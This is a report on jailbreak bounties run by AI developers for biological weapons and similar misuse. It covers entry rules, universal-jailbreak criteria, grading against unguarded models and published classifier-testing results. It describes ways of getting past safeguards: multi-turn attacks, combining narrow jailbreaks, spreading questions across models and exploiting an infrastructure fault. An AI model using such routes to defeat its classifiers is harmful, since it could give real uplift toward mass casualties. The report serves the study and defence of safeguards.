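# Can jailbreak bounties find real routes to catastrophic misuse?

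## What a jailbreak bounty is and what it is meant to find

A jailbreak bounty is an offer by an AI developer to pay outsiders who can make one of its models give help that the developer has tried to block. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both run such programmes. These chiefly target help with biological weapons, though some rounds have also covered chemical, radiological, nuclear or cyber attacks. When Anthropic announced its first such programme on 8 August 2024, no technology company had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in a chatbot's output, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024).

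The worry behind these programmes is that a malicious user could find a catastrophic-misuse route, meaning a repeatable way to get a model to give help that materially raises the chance of mass harm. Participants submit jailbreaks, which may or may not amount to such routes.

### Safeguards, jailbreaks and uplift

Developers limit misuse with several layers of safeguards. They train the model to refuse certain requests. They also run classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those they flag as harmful. They monitor accounts for signs of abuse and restrict who can use each version of a model. Anthropic's May 2025 safeguards plan listed real-time classifiers, more powerful offline classifiers that look for jailbreak attempts, an exemption for users its staff had vetted by hand, and a bug bounty. Because the company counts the bounty as one of its safeguards,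 overestimating the bounty's value means overestimating the protection as a whole.

The layers let some dangerous requests through partly because developers choose not to make them stricter. Many requests, especially in cybersecurity, are useful to both defenders and attackers, and a classifier strict enough to stop every dangerous one would also stop a lot of honest work. In July 2026, Anthropic said it had widened the "safety margin" for its model Claude Fable 5, which is the band of probably harmless requests that its classifiers block as a precaution. It still expected to let many dual-use requests through.

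A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards and produce output they are meant to block. The safeguards include separate layers, such as the model's own refusals and classifiers, so defeating one layer may achieve little. In June 2026 a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied that overcoming the model's refusals does not disable the classifiers, that some of the outputs shown had not come from Fable 5, and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Anthropic was judging its own product, which is a problem in every bounty.

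Jailbreaks also differ in reach. A narrow jailbreak unlocks only one behaviour or answer, and depends on the details of the question. A universal jailbreak is one technique that works across a wide range of harmful requests. Developers expect narrow jailbreaks. In its discussion of access to Fable 5, Anthropic conceded that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to them, and that someone will probably find universal ones in time, although no tester had yet found one for that model. A bounty that paid for each narrow jailbreak would be paying for something already known to exist. Universal jailbreaks are also arguably more dangerous when an attack takes several steps, because a technique that works on many requests is more likely to cover them all.

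How much a jailbreak matters depends on uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model's help than with other available tools. Uplift can change even if the model doesn't. Anthropic's July 2026 post gives the example of Log4Shell, a software vulnerability. If a jailbroken model had found it in December 2021, when the example assumes no other tool could, the attacker would have gained a great deal. Finding it with a jailbroken model today would add nothing, since every scanner detects it.

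A universal jailbreak might get a model to answer every question on a list and still not provide a route to catastrophic misuse, because the answers are no better than a textbook's. A narrower technique might be more dangerous if the one question it gets answered covers the step that a malicious user could not manage alone. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks lets graders raise a rating when one output is dangerous enough, even if the technique behind it is narrow or unreliable. Bounties for biology still test for universality, using a fixed set of questions and a threshold that varies between programmes. A fixed set gives every entrant the same task, but it is only a proxy for the misuse the developer fears.

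### What the bounties borrow from software security

In an ordinary bug bounty, a company invites independent researchers to attack its software and pays for the real flaws they report. According to Axios, companies do this to catch bugs they might otherwise miss and to give hackers a reason to report flaws instead of exploiting them. Anthropic's ordinary security bounty pays only for reports with enough detail to reproduce the problem.

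Bounties for software flaws can pay more than any jailbreak bounty. OpenAI raised its software bounty in November 2026 so that an exceptional critical finding could earn $172,000 with bonuses, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). That is more than three times the company's top reward for a biological jailbreak, $50,000. Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* notes that the larger figure is an illustration and that no one has yet received it, but it gives some idea of what a skilled attacker could earn by finding software flaws instead.

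Software security also has a custom called coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher reports a flaw privately and the developer gets time to fix it before publication. The agreed period of silence is called an embargo. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Anthropic asks researchers who find a flaw affecting several AI services to report it to each company separately.

Jailbreak bounties usually rely instead on a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids a participant to reveal specified information and that, unlike an embargo, may not expire. One argument for treating jailbreaks differently is that software flaws can generally be patched, whereas some jailbreaks exploit a basic capability of the model and, as Anthropic acknowledges in its draft scale, take a long time to fix. Yet the same post defends public disclosure of software vulnerabilities on the ground that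 defenders gain more from such reports than attackers do. Whether this is also true of jailbreaks is disputed.

### From application to repair

Researchers must apply before they can attack Claude under the continuing programme that Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) sets out. Anthropic reviews applications on a rolling basis and invites successful candidates through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties for others. OpenAI's early rounds required a name, an affiliation, a brief track record and a 150-word plan, and OpenAI also invited people from its own list of trusted "bio red-teamers". (Red-teaming is attacking a system with permission in order to find its weaknesses.) Vetting keeps strangers from seeing a list of harmful questions, but it may also exclude talented amateurs who have no track record.

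The researcher must first sign an NDA. Anthropic then shares its set of biological questions and gives her free access to a test version of its most advanced model, with the same classifiers that guard the public one. She may use it only for authorised red-teaming. Testing this version matters because a jailbreak of an old model or a stripped-down copy might fail against the live system. Anthropic says it also aims to use the programme to test whether its monitoring can detect vulnerabilities.

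The participant's task is to find one technique that gets detailed answers across the set of questions. OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 rounds were stricter, requiring a single prompt to get answers to every question, starting from a clean chat and without triggering moderation.

If she thinks she has succeeded, she files a report on HackerOne. Anthropic uses an internal rubric to grade how detailed and accurate the answers are, and pays more for higher grades, up to $35,000 for each novel universal jailbreak. The decision is at Anthropic's "sole criteria and discretion". Under OpenAI's GPT-5.5 terms, only the first universal jailbreak earned the full prize. OpenAI could choose to give a smaller award for a partial success, meaning a finding that passed some of the test or passed it by means that did not qualify for the main prize.

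The researcher sees less of the repair stage than of any other. Anthropic may use her submission indefinitely for safety research and model development. In its public terms, the company doesn't set a deadline for fixing the jailbreak or promise to announce the fix. Even after Anthropic has resolved the jailbreak, she may not describe it without the company's consent.

Repairs can be more visible when testing happens outside a bounty. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an independent assessment of an OpenAI model. The testers received access on 26 October 2026 and sent preliminary findings four days later. An early variant of the model, tested with the separate classifiers switched off, rarely refused the requests in one of their benchmarks. OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused all of them, and SecureBio published its account on 2 December. Variants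 with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the repair strengthened a backup layer but did not fix a flaw in the public system.

### The programmes since 2024

Anthropic started the series in August 2024 with a private test of safeguards it had not yet deployed, described in *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*. The test covered cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. In February 2025 the company held a week-long public demonstration of its Constitutional Classifiers, a classifier system that follows a written list of principles about permitted and forbidden content. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports 339 participants, who had to pass eight levels, each with its own question.

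Anthropic (2025) returned to an invitation-only bounty in May to test an updated version of the classifiers. That round closed on 18 May, and four days later its participants moved to a new programme focused on Claude Opus 4.

OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) announced the company's first round, which covered ChatGPT agent, in July 2025. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) repeated the format for a new model. In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the questions from ten to five and limited testing to one application, Codex Desktop. On 9 July, OpenAI (2026) converted that round into a continuing private programme and doubled the top reward.

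| Programme | Scope | Access | Top reward | Disclosure terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2024 | Undeployed safeguards; CBRN and cyber | Application, then invitation | $15,000 | None in the announcement |
| Anthropic's demonstration, 3–10 February 2025 (HackerOne) | Classifiers on a demo version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet; CBRN | Public demonstration | $20,000 | None in HackerOne's account |
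| Anthropic, May 2025 | Unreleased classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet; CBRN | Application, then invitation | $25,000 | None in the announcement |
| Anthropic, continuing; terms of 16 March 2026 | Live classifiers on its most advanced model; biology | Rolling application, then invitation | $35,000 | NDA; participants may reveal that the programme exists and that they take part |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Ten questions; biology and chemistry | Application or invitation | $25,000 | NDA on prompts, completions, findings and communications |
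| OpenAI, GPT-5, August–September 2025 (applications) | Ten questions; biology and chemistry | Application or invitation | $25,000 | Same NDA coverage |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5, April–July 2026 | Five questions; biology; Codex Desktop only | Application or invitation | $25,000, then $50,000 from 9 July | Same NDA coverage |
| OpenAI, continuing from 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 and later models; biology | Rolling application | $50,000 | NDA |

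Rewards have risen, but the bounties cover fewer subjects. Anthropic began with CBRN and cyber and now pays only for biology. OpenAI dropped chemistry between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Neither company's continuing programme offers a reward for a universal jailbreak for chemical weapons.

Cyber jailbreaks have since returned to scope through a separate reporting channel. The US government placed export controls on Fable 5 on 12 June 2026 and lifted them on 30 June, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic concluded that the industry had no consistent way to evaluate jailbreaks, Quartz (2026) reported, and it promised a HackerOne channel for cyber jailbreaks and a severity scale shared with other companies. The July post that opened the channel mentions neither a reward nor disclosure terms. By November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had proposed its own rating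 system. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compares that system to the scoring of software flaws.

Neither company appears to have announced new terms for its biological bounty between July and early December 2026. In late October, the notice from OpenAI (2026) still listed GPT-5.6 as the only model in scope after 27 July, and said the company would tell its researchers about later changes. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. The programme is supposed to follow the company's frontier models, so participants may well be testing Astra, but the public notice doesn't show whether they are.

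### What "reliable" could mean

Supporters of bounties argue that they bring in skills that developers lack. Dane Sherrets of HackerOne says the habit of hunting for flaws others miss is distinct from the work of building and reinforcing models. His employer sells bounties, but other firms also seek outside attackers. Gray Swan, an AI security company, relaunched a public contest in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Sceptics reply that bounties produce unreliable reports, false reassurance or findings that stay secret. The open-source software project curl ended its bounty in January 2026 after receiving many unreliable reports, many of them AI-generated, according to Clubic. HackerOne's report volume rose by 22% in a single quarter (Ng, 2026, *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports*). Both examples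 come from software bounties, and a jailbreak programme that vets its entrants should have less of this problem. The other two complaints apply more to jailbreak bounties. A null result, where nobody finds a qualifying jailbreak, can make a developer look safe when the search was weak, and an NDA can keep a real finding from everyone else who needs it.

These complaints concern different failures, and "how reliable are bounties?" runs them together. It is better to ask three things separately.

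Whether a bounty finds the dangerous flaws that exist depends on who is allowed to take part, how long they search, what they could earn elsewhere and what its scope leaves out. For example, a bounty that uses only biology questions will not reveal a weakness that appears only in chemistry.

**Are its reported findings real?** An entrant may pass the test with answers that are wrong, or that are correct but freely available. A grader may also dismiss a narrow finding that would have helped a capable attacker. Even with accurate grading, a bounty might miss most of the flaws that exist, because graders only see what entrants submit.

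A developer may know how hard people searched for jailbreaks and how good the winning answers were. A government or rival company also needs some of that information to decide how far to trust the safeguards. Independent tests show how it can be made public. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), published in July by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak four leading models reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the testing, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. Readers can see which models failed and dispute the method. By contrast, participants in Anthropic's continuing bounty need permission to reveal which model they tested or what the questions were.

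## What counts as a successful jailbreak

To win the main prize in a biological jailbreak bounty, a participant must make a single technique work on every question in a secret set. The developer decides how many questions to ask, how good the answers must be and how the participant may obtain them. Those decisions affect how much anyone can infer about catastrophic misuse from a win or the lack of one.

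### The question set and the pass mark

Anthropic's first bounty had ten questions (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*). *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used eight questions to test later versions of the same safeguards. OpenAI reduced its number of questions from ten to five, and Anthropic's current terms don't give a number.

Halving the number of questions doesn't necessarily make a test easier. In Anthropic's ten-question round, more than 30 reports contained an acceptable answer to the easiest question, but only four contained one to the hardest. Five questions as hard as that one would make a harder test than ten easy ones, and outsiders cannot tell how hard OpenAI's questions are. Sharma and colleagues recommend choosing questions that malicious actors would need answered. They also call their ten questions "non-infohazardous",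 which presumably means reading them would not teach a participant anything dangerous. These aims conflict to some extent, since a precise question about the hardest step of a weapons project would reveal which step that was.

A jailbroken answer had to be detailed to pass. Sharma and colleagues put the questions to an unguarded version of the model, trained to help without refusing, and used its answers to generate a marking scheme listing the key information for each question. Another model checked participants' answers against the scheme, and an answer passed if it scored at least half the unguarded model's average. If the unguarded model averaged 16 points on a question, for instance, a jailbroken answer needed eight. The researchers also counted the answers that matched the unguarded model's detail, but payment depended on reaching half its average score. Participants therefore had no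 financial reason to keep improving an answer once it had passed, and some may have been able to develop stronger attacks.

Cunningham and colleagues kept the half mark and counted successes in two ways. An attack that passed on more than five of the eight questions was a "high-risk vulnerability", and one that passed on all eight was also a universal jailbreak. Against an older version of the classifiers, participants found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities, of which four were universal. Against the newest version they found one, which passed on six or seven questions, so Anthropic could truthfully report that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for that system.

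### One prompt or one technique

OpenAI and Anthropic both ask for a universal jailbreak, but they define it somewhat differently. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) and in the GPT-5.5 round, it meant a single prompt that worked from a clean chat without triggering moderation. Participants therefore couldn't use earlier messages to set up the prompt, and a prompt that OpenAI's monitoring flagged didn't count even if the model answered it.

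Anthropic asks for a technique instead of a prompt. Sharma and colleagues' definition covers automated methods, and some participants in their round ran attacks over many turns. Anthropic's current terms require detailed answers, but not a clean chat or an absence of flags. OpenAI's public terms require only that the prompt "successfully answer" the questions, and they don't define success.

A prompt that passed OpenAI's test would be alarming because anyone could copy it. Anthropic's wider definition also covers methods that take skill or software to operate, which a well-resourced attacker would have. But OpenAI's stricter test can rule out a technique that gets every answer but needs three messages. In the GPT-5 round, OpenAI offered a smaller prize to the first team that got every answer using several prompts, but its GPT-5.5 terms list no such prize.

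The moderation condition is harder to judge. It makes sense for an attacker who depends on the model for a long time. Someone who spends months on a weapons project would probably need to avoid flags, because OpenAI can ban the account. But an attacker who needs only two answers might get them before being banned, or open another account.

### Why the test demands every answer

Universality matters most for non-experts. Sharma and colleagues argue that a model gives non-experts significant uplift only if it helps with the vast majority of their questions and its answers are specific enough to act on and reliably accurate, since non-experts usually can't check them. A universal jailbreak meets these conditions because it effectively removes the model's safeguards.

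They illustrate the argument with a simplified project that has *N* steps in sequence. Their most successful participant matched the unguarded model's detail on six questions out of ten, so they gave an attacker a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step and only partial information the rest of the time. If partial information is useless and the steps are independent, the chance of completing the project is 0.6^*N*, or about 0.6% for ten steps and 0.004% for twenty. A technique that worked 95% of the time would give chances of about 60% and 36%. Over ten steps, the more general technique is about a hundred times more likely to succeed.

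Sharma and colleagues present this calculation as an illustration, and its result depends heavily on what the attacker already knows. If textbooks cover eight of the ten steps, the attacker needs the AI model for only two, and the weaker technique succeeds 36% of the time instead of 0.6%. The attacker can also ask again after a bad answer, which would help with random failures but may not help if the classifiers block a whole topic. Universality is a good proxy for danger when the attacker needs the AI model for almost every step, but a poor one when they lack only one or two pieces.

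### How a pass can overstate the danger

Some jailbreaks make the model much less capable. Cunningham and colleagues measured this by testing Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level biology, chemistry and physics. The model normally scored 74.2%, but it scored 49% under one jailbreak and 32.3% under another. The lowest score is only slightly better than the 25% expected from guessing, since each question has four options.

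A model in that state might still write long, detailed answers, and a non-expert would struggle to tell which were wrong. A technique could therefore pass on every question and still fail the requirement for reliable information. How often this happens in bounties is unclear, because the experiment covered only one model and two techniques, and a general science exam differs from a set of weapons questions. Anthropic also takes the gap between the two scores as a sign that attackers could develop techniques that preserve more of the model's ability. A developer could check each winning jailbreak by running it on a science benchmark, but neither company's public terms mention doing so.

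Participants also get help that a real attacker wouldn't have. For most of the first bounty, Sharma and colleagues told participants which of their answers had passed and allowed them one more attempt. A malicious novice has no marking scheme and may not know that an answer is missing something.

Even with accurate answers, a person has to do the laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with minimal laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, they worked alone on tasks that modelled the process of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers gave 77 of them the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and gave the other 76 the internet without AI. The models ran without safety classifiers, so participants did not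 have to get past the safeguard that Anthropic's bounty tests.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the task that required analysing genetic sequences, the models often supplied incorrect details. The AI group submitted their first requests for materials sooner in that task, but they were about as likely as the internet group to ask for the right ones. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

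The trial is the best public evidence that AI can answer people's questions without making them more likely to succeed, but it doesn't show that the uplift was zero. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues also pooled the results across tasks. This analysis, which they had not planned in advance, suggested that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

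The participants were novices with four hours of training in how to use the models, and they didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. The models are also more than a year old. OpenAI has since released newer ones, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with a 2026 model. Hong and colleagues caution against using the results as a worst-case estimate.

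Some researchers think such results could make people complacent. RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* disputes the importance of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people usually learn by doing. It cites a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive, and dialogues in which three models from 2024 gave accurate instructions. A single case can show that a determined person may succeed, but not how often or how much a model would help. The trial does give the argument some support, since five people completed the core tasks without AI or a teacher, and novices in both groups did better at growing cells than the researchers had expected.

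The trial also complicates the case for universality. Novices need the most answers, so a universal jailbreak matters most to them, but they are also the least able to spot a wrong answer or carry out a right one. A trained biologist could do both but would need fewer answers.

### Dangerous routes outside the test

A trained attacker may only need a narrow jailbreak that reveals the one step they don't know. A bounty that requires answers to every question would give that jailbreak a low score, so participants may not look for it. The question set may also omit a critical step, and the bounty then can't detect a jailbreak that reveals that step.

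Attackers can also combine jailbreaks. Sharma and colleagues allowed for this by combining each participant's reports, and found that nobody matched the unguarded model's detail on more than six questions. They did not publish a total for all participants together, but even the hardest question had four successful reports at the half mark, so the participants had between them obtained passing answers to all ten questions. No single report contained all ten. Many of those answers probably scored higher than they deserved, so a group pooling them would not have had ten good answers. Still, requiring one technique to answer every question overlooks attackers who use several.

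An attacker can also use more than one model. Each company's bounty covers its own products, but a malicious user could ask a weakly guarded model the easier questions and save the strongest model for the rest. The results on FAR.AI's leaderboard suggest this would be cheap. Neither company can run a bounty on a competitor's system without permission, so this route would need a joint or independent test.

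OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty covered only Codex Desktop, an application built mainly for programming. A technique that worked in ChatGPT but failed in Codex was out of scope, even though both used the same model. OpenAI did not explain the restriction in its terms. Limiting the test to one application may have made results easier to reproduce, but it also meant that a lack of winners would be evidence only about Codex Desktop. The July 2026 notice for OpenAI's continuing programme doesn't name an application.

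People working on a long project also don't limit themselves to a fixed set of questions. Participants in the wet-lab trial sent an average of 23 prompts a day, many of them presumably about problems they had not foreseen. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their test used preset questions in a chatbot, and they leave open how the safeguards would perform in other settings. Long use could help the attacker, who can ask for help when something goes wrong, but it could also help the developer, because each additional prompt gives its monitoring another chance to detect the misuse.

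### One set of attempts under three criteria

Changing the criterion can completely change a result, even when the evidence stays the same. The invented example below has five techniques and a test of eight questions.

| Technique | Questions answered | Any harmful answer? | Most questions answered? | All questions answered by one technique? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Yes | No | No |
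| B | 5, 6, 7, 8 | Yes | No | No |
| C | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | Yes | Yes | No |
| D | 7 | Yes | No | No |
| E | None | No | No | No |
| **Success rate** | | **80%** | **20%** | **0%** |

A researcher who counts any harmful answer would report that 80% of the attacks succeeded. A bounty that requires one technique to answer all eight questions would have no winner. Both results would be accurate, but neither would show that an attacker could get all eight answers by combining A and B. D could also be more dangerous than C, even though C answers six questions, if D answers question 7 and that question covers the only step an attacker couldn't manage alone.

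News coverage of a Cisco study shows how easily readers can lose sight of what counted as a successful jailbreak. The headline of Constantin's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (2026), published in July, also included attack success rates as high as 88%. That number matches a result in Conley and Chang's *Proprietary Problems* (2026), Cisco's May study of harmful content in general.

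Conley and Chang tested 15 commercial models with 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 multi-turn attacks. They counted an attack as successful if the attacker achieved the objective, whether or not the same technique worked on anything else. The success rate for multi-turn attacks ranged from 7.89% for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite to 88.30% for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off. With reasoning on, Grok's rate fell to 43.47%. No Claude model exceeded 16.20%.

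The 88% is therefore the worst result for one configuration of one model, across many kinds of content. Among the single prompts, hate speech, profanity and specialised advice had the highest success rates. Cisco's team deliberately included prompts that tended to succeed, and the study did not cover finished products with their own content filters. Conley and Chang warn against treating the rate as an absolute measure of harm.

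Digital Trends' *Experts find it’s easy to manipulate AI chatbots* relays a Wall Street Journal report that Cisco's researchers also elicited potentially dangerous biological information from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, getting past their safeguards within five turns. It doesn't give a success rate or report whether one technique worked across many questions. The answers might have failed a bounty's test, or they might have included the specific information that some attacker lacked.

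Cisco's study is more useful for showing how the form of an attack affects its success. Against GPT-5.4, 2.74% of single prompts and 24.68% of attacks over several turns succeeded. For Gemini 3 Pro, the rates were 18.10% and 73.35%. OpenAI's biological bounty asks for a single prompt, so it could miss a weakness to longer attacks if one exists in biology. But Amazon's three Nova models resisted longer attacks better than single prompts, in one case by almost 35 percentage points, so a bounty that tested only long conversations would have missed their main weakness.

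## What the bounties have found

Most of the public evidence on what jailbreak bounties find comes from Anthropic, which has released figures for several rounds since 2024. The figures all concern classifiers that the company has since replaced or that were too strict to deploy, so they are better evidence of what a bounty can find than of how safe any current model is.

### The first classifier bounty

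Anthropic received 800 applications for its first bounty and invited 405 people, choosing them for their available time, red-teaming experience and ethical judgement. They included university professors, experienced contractors and what Sharma and colleagues call "motivated newcomers". Only about 183 took an active part, by the low standard of sending at least 15 prompts and having at least three of them blocked. Participants had two months to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten CBRN questions, and Anthropic told them how the safeguards were built.

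The company usually says that participants spent "over 3,000 hours", which is the low end of an estimate. The researchers estimated the time from usage logs, calibrated with surveys in which participants reported their own hours. Their central estimate was 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), or an average of about 26 hours per active participant. They warn that the self-reports may have made this estimate too high.

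Participants filed 113 reports. Nine passed on more than six questions when answers needed at least half the detail the unguarded model gave, but none passed on all ten. When the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report passed on more than five. Anthropic still paid out $95,000, because it paid more for each question answered and did not require all ten. Almost $3,000 of that was for the surveys, and the rest comes to roughly $20 per estimated hour of work.

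One report looked like a universal jailbreak at first, but Anthropic traced it to a fault in the software around the classifier, which let a short stretch of text through after the classifier had flagged the answer. Sharma and colleagues left the report out of their count because the classifier had worked. That is reasonable in a paper about classifiers, but a malicious user would not care which component had failed. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (May 2025) treats jailbreaks caused by infrastructure faults as legitimate vulnerabilities. By that standard, the first bounty found a serious vulnerability in the whole system, which a test of the classifier alone would have missed.

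The result also came from an impractical prototype, which Anthropic had set to be so cautious that it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. Sharma and colleagues then built a less restrictive version that blocked more than 95% of a large set of machine-generated attacks and raised refusals of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. That version covered only chemical weapons, and the bounty's participants never attacked it.

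In a follow-up experiment, the researchers ran a random tenth of the participants' prompts against models with different safeguards. With both classifiers in place, 0.5% of the prompts produced a passing answer. With the model's refusal training alone, about 14% did. With no safeguards at all, only about 16% did, probably because participants had altered the questions so much to get past the safeguards that the model no longer answered the original ones. The classifiers did most of the blocking, but about five prompts in six would have failed against a model with no safeguards, so a large number of attempts is weaker evidence of a rigorous test than it seems.

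### The public demonstration

The February 2025 public demonstration used newer classifiers than the first bounty, and its eight questions were all about chemical weapons. Participants learned immediately from an automated grader whether an answer had passed.

According to Anthropic's safeguards report, the published figure of 339 participants counts only those who passed the first question. Nobody outside the company knows how many tried and failed, so the success rate among everyone who took part is unknown. In an update to its February post on the classifiers, Anthropic reported more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of effort.

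Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four entrants did on the sixth and seventh days, and they shared $55,000. Anthropic judged that only one of them, a team of Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, had a universal jailbreak. It called a second entrant's jailbreak borderline because the entrant had to feed in parts of the answer to pass the last question and rework the technique for some of the other questions. The other two entrants used several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne.

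The five days without a pass are less impressive than they sound, because the first passes came about when one would expect if the job takes a week of hard work. Anthropic estimates that the four successful entrants each needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. Someone who started on the first morning and worked seven hours a day would not have reached 33 hours until late on the fifth day. Anthropic also announced the cash prizes only on the third day, so some of the strongest entrants may have started late.

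Those hours are probably the demonstration's most useful result, since they give a rough estimate of the work needed to find a universal jailbreak of that system. According to the safeguards report, entrants who had already passed seven questions still needed at least three hours of active work to pass the eighth. On the sixth question, they needed at least 40 rounds of feedback from the grader. So even a technique that eventually worked on every question needed a good deal of adjustment before it worked on a new one.

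The passing answers also scored lower than an unguarded model's. Summed over the eight questions, their average scores came to about 69% of the unguarded model's total. Anthropic says the unguarded scores were "consistently much higher", which is true of seven questions, but on the second question the jailbroken answers scored slightly better, 4.8 against 4.4. The company also concedes that entrants moved on as soon as they had passed, so the gap is partly due to their not trying to improve passing answers.

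Anthropic gives two reasons why the demonstration was easier than a real attack. The first is that participants had their answers graded instantly, while a malicious user could check an answer about chemical weapons only by following the instructions, which is slow, difficult and dangerous. The instant grading probably helped participants a lot, given how many rounds of feedback they needed.

The second is that Anthropic froze the classifiers for the whole week, so entrants could spend days refining an attack against them. On a live system, the company could have watched for accounts that repeatedly triggered the classifiers, investigated those users and updated the classifiers once it saw which attacks worked. This argument holds only if Anthropic would have noticed in time, which the demonstration did not test.

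The demonstration was in some ways harder than a real attack would be. Entrants had seven days, while a real attacker can take months. Anthropic was also preparing to deploy smaller classifiers than the ones in its public tests, and it wanted them to block fewer harmless requests. The safeguards report acknowledges that the deployed system might therefore be less robust than these results imply.

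People spent a similar number of hours on the first bounty and the demonstration, but only the demonstration had a winner. Anthropic had relaxed the classifiers in between, which could explain this. But it had also changed the questions, sped up the feedback and let anyone take part, and any of these could have made the difference.

### The May 2025 bounty

The next round was private, and Anthropic does not appear to have published separate results for it. The safeguards report, released the same month, combines the bounty's findings with those of other red-teaming. It mentions "several jailbreaking methods" that could extract the kind of information the classifiers were meant to block. This information was usually much worse than what an unguarded model would have given, "but this has varied". Anthropic says it had effective remedies for all of these methods.

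The published report does not say how many people took part, how long they worked, or which of the methods came from the bounty. It is a redacted version of an internal report, so the company may well have this information. Without it, a reader can't tell how many of the jailbreaks, if any, the bounty found.

Better figures may have appeared eight months later, when Cunningham and colleagues reported tests of four successive versions of the classifiers. The first version guarded Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model used in the May bounty. The second guarded Claude Opus 4, the subject of the follow-up bounty announced in Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025). The first two tests are therefore probably the May bounty and its successor, although this is not stated in either source and Anthropic may have pooled several rounds.

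If the match is right, the May bounty was far more productive than the safeguards report suggests. Participants found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities and reported that the four universal ones took an average of only 27 hours to find.

### Turning findings into repairs

A bounty protects people only if the developer acts on what it finds. Under Anthropic's May 2025 plan, adjusting the existing classifiers would often take one to ten days. An attack that exposed a more basic weakness would require new defences, which could take weeks or months.

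To test the faster kind of repair, Anthropic took about 16,000 prompts from the first bounty and split them by date. A language model wrote variations on the earlier attacks, and the company trained a new classifier on them. The share of later attacks that succeeded fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it another hour or two, though deploying it could add days. The new classifier also blocked more harmless material. On one set of advanced biology questions, the false alarm rate rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

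This is good evidence that bounty reports are useful as training data, but weaker evidence that the repair would hold, because the later attackers were trying to beat the old classifier and had never seen the new one. Someone facing the retrained version would look for whatever it still missed. The same problem affects the company's report that its release candidate blocked 98.3% of a collection of successful bounty attacks, compared with 93.1% for the previous system.

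Cunningham and colleagues describe the slower kind of repair in detail. Further testing of the old design revealed two families of attack that it handled badly, partly because it examined the user's prompt and the model's answer separately. Anthropic replaced the pair of classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the prompt. High-risk finds per attempt fell by more than half, but the new classifier cost about 50% more to run. Anthropic then redesigned the system twice more, mainly to reduce that cost.

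| Classifiers tested | Model protected | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Of which universal | High-risk finds per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks of prompt and answer | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 1.87 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.89 |
| Two-stage version | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Production-grade version | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.51 |

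The first redesign seems to have made a real difference, but it is much less clear that the last one did. At the rate in the third row, 198,000 attempts would have produced between one and two finds, and they produced one. Anthropic also points out that finding a high-risk vulnerability in the production-grade version took at least 30 hours, the longest minimum of the four. With a single find, though, the minimum is just the time that one person took. The one universal jailbreak in the second row took 100 hours.

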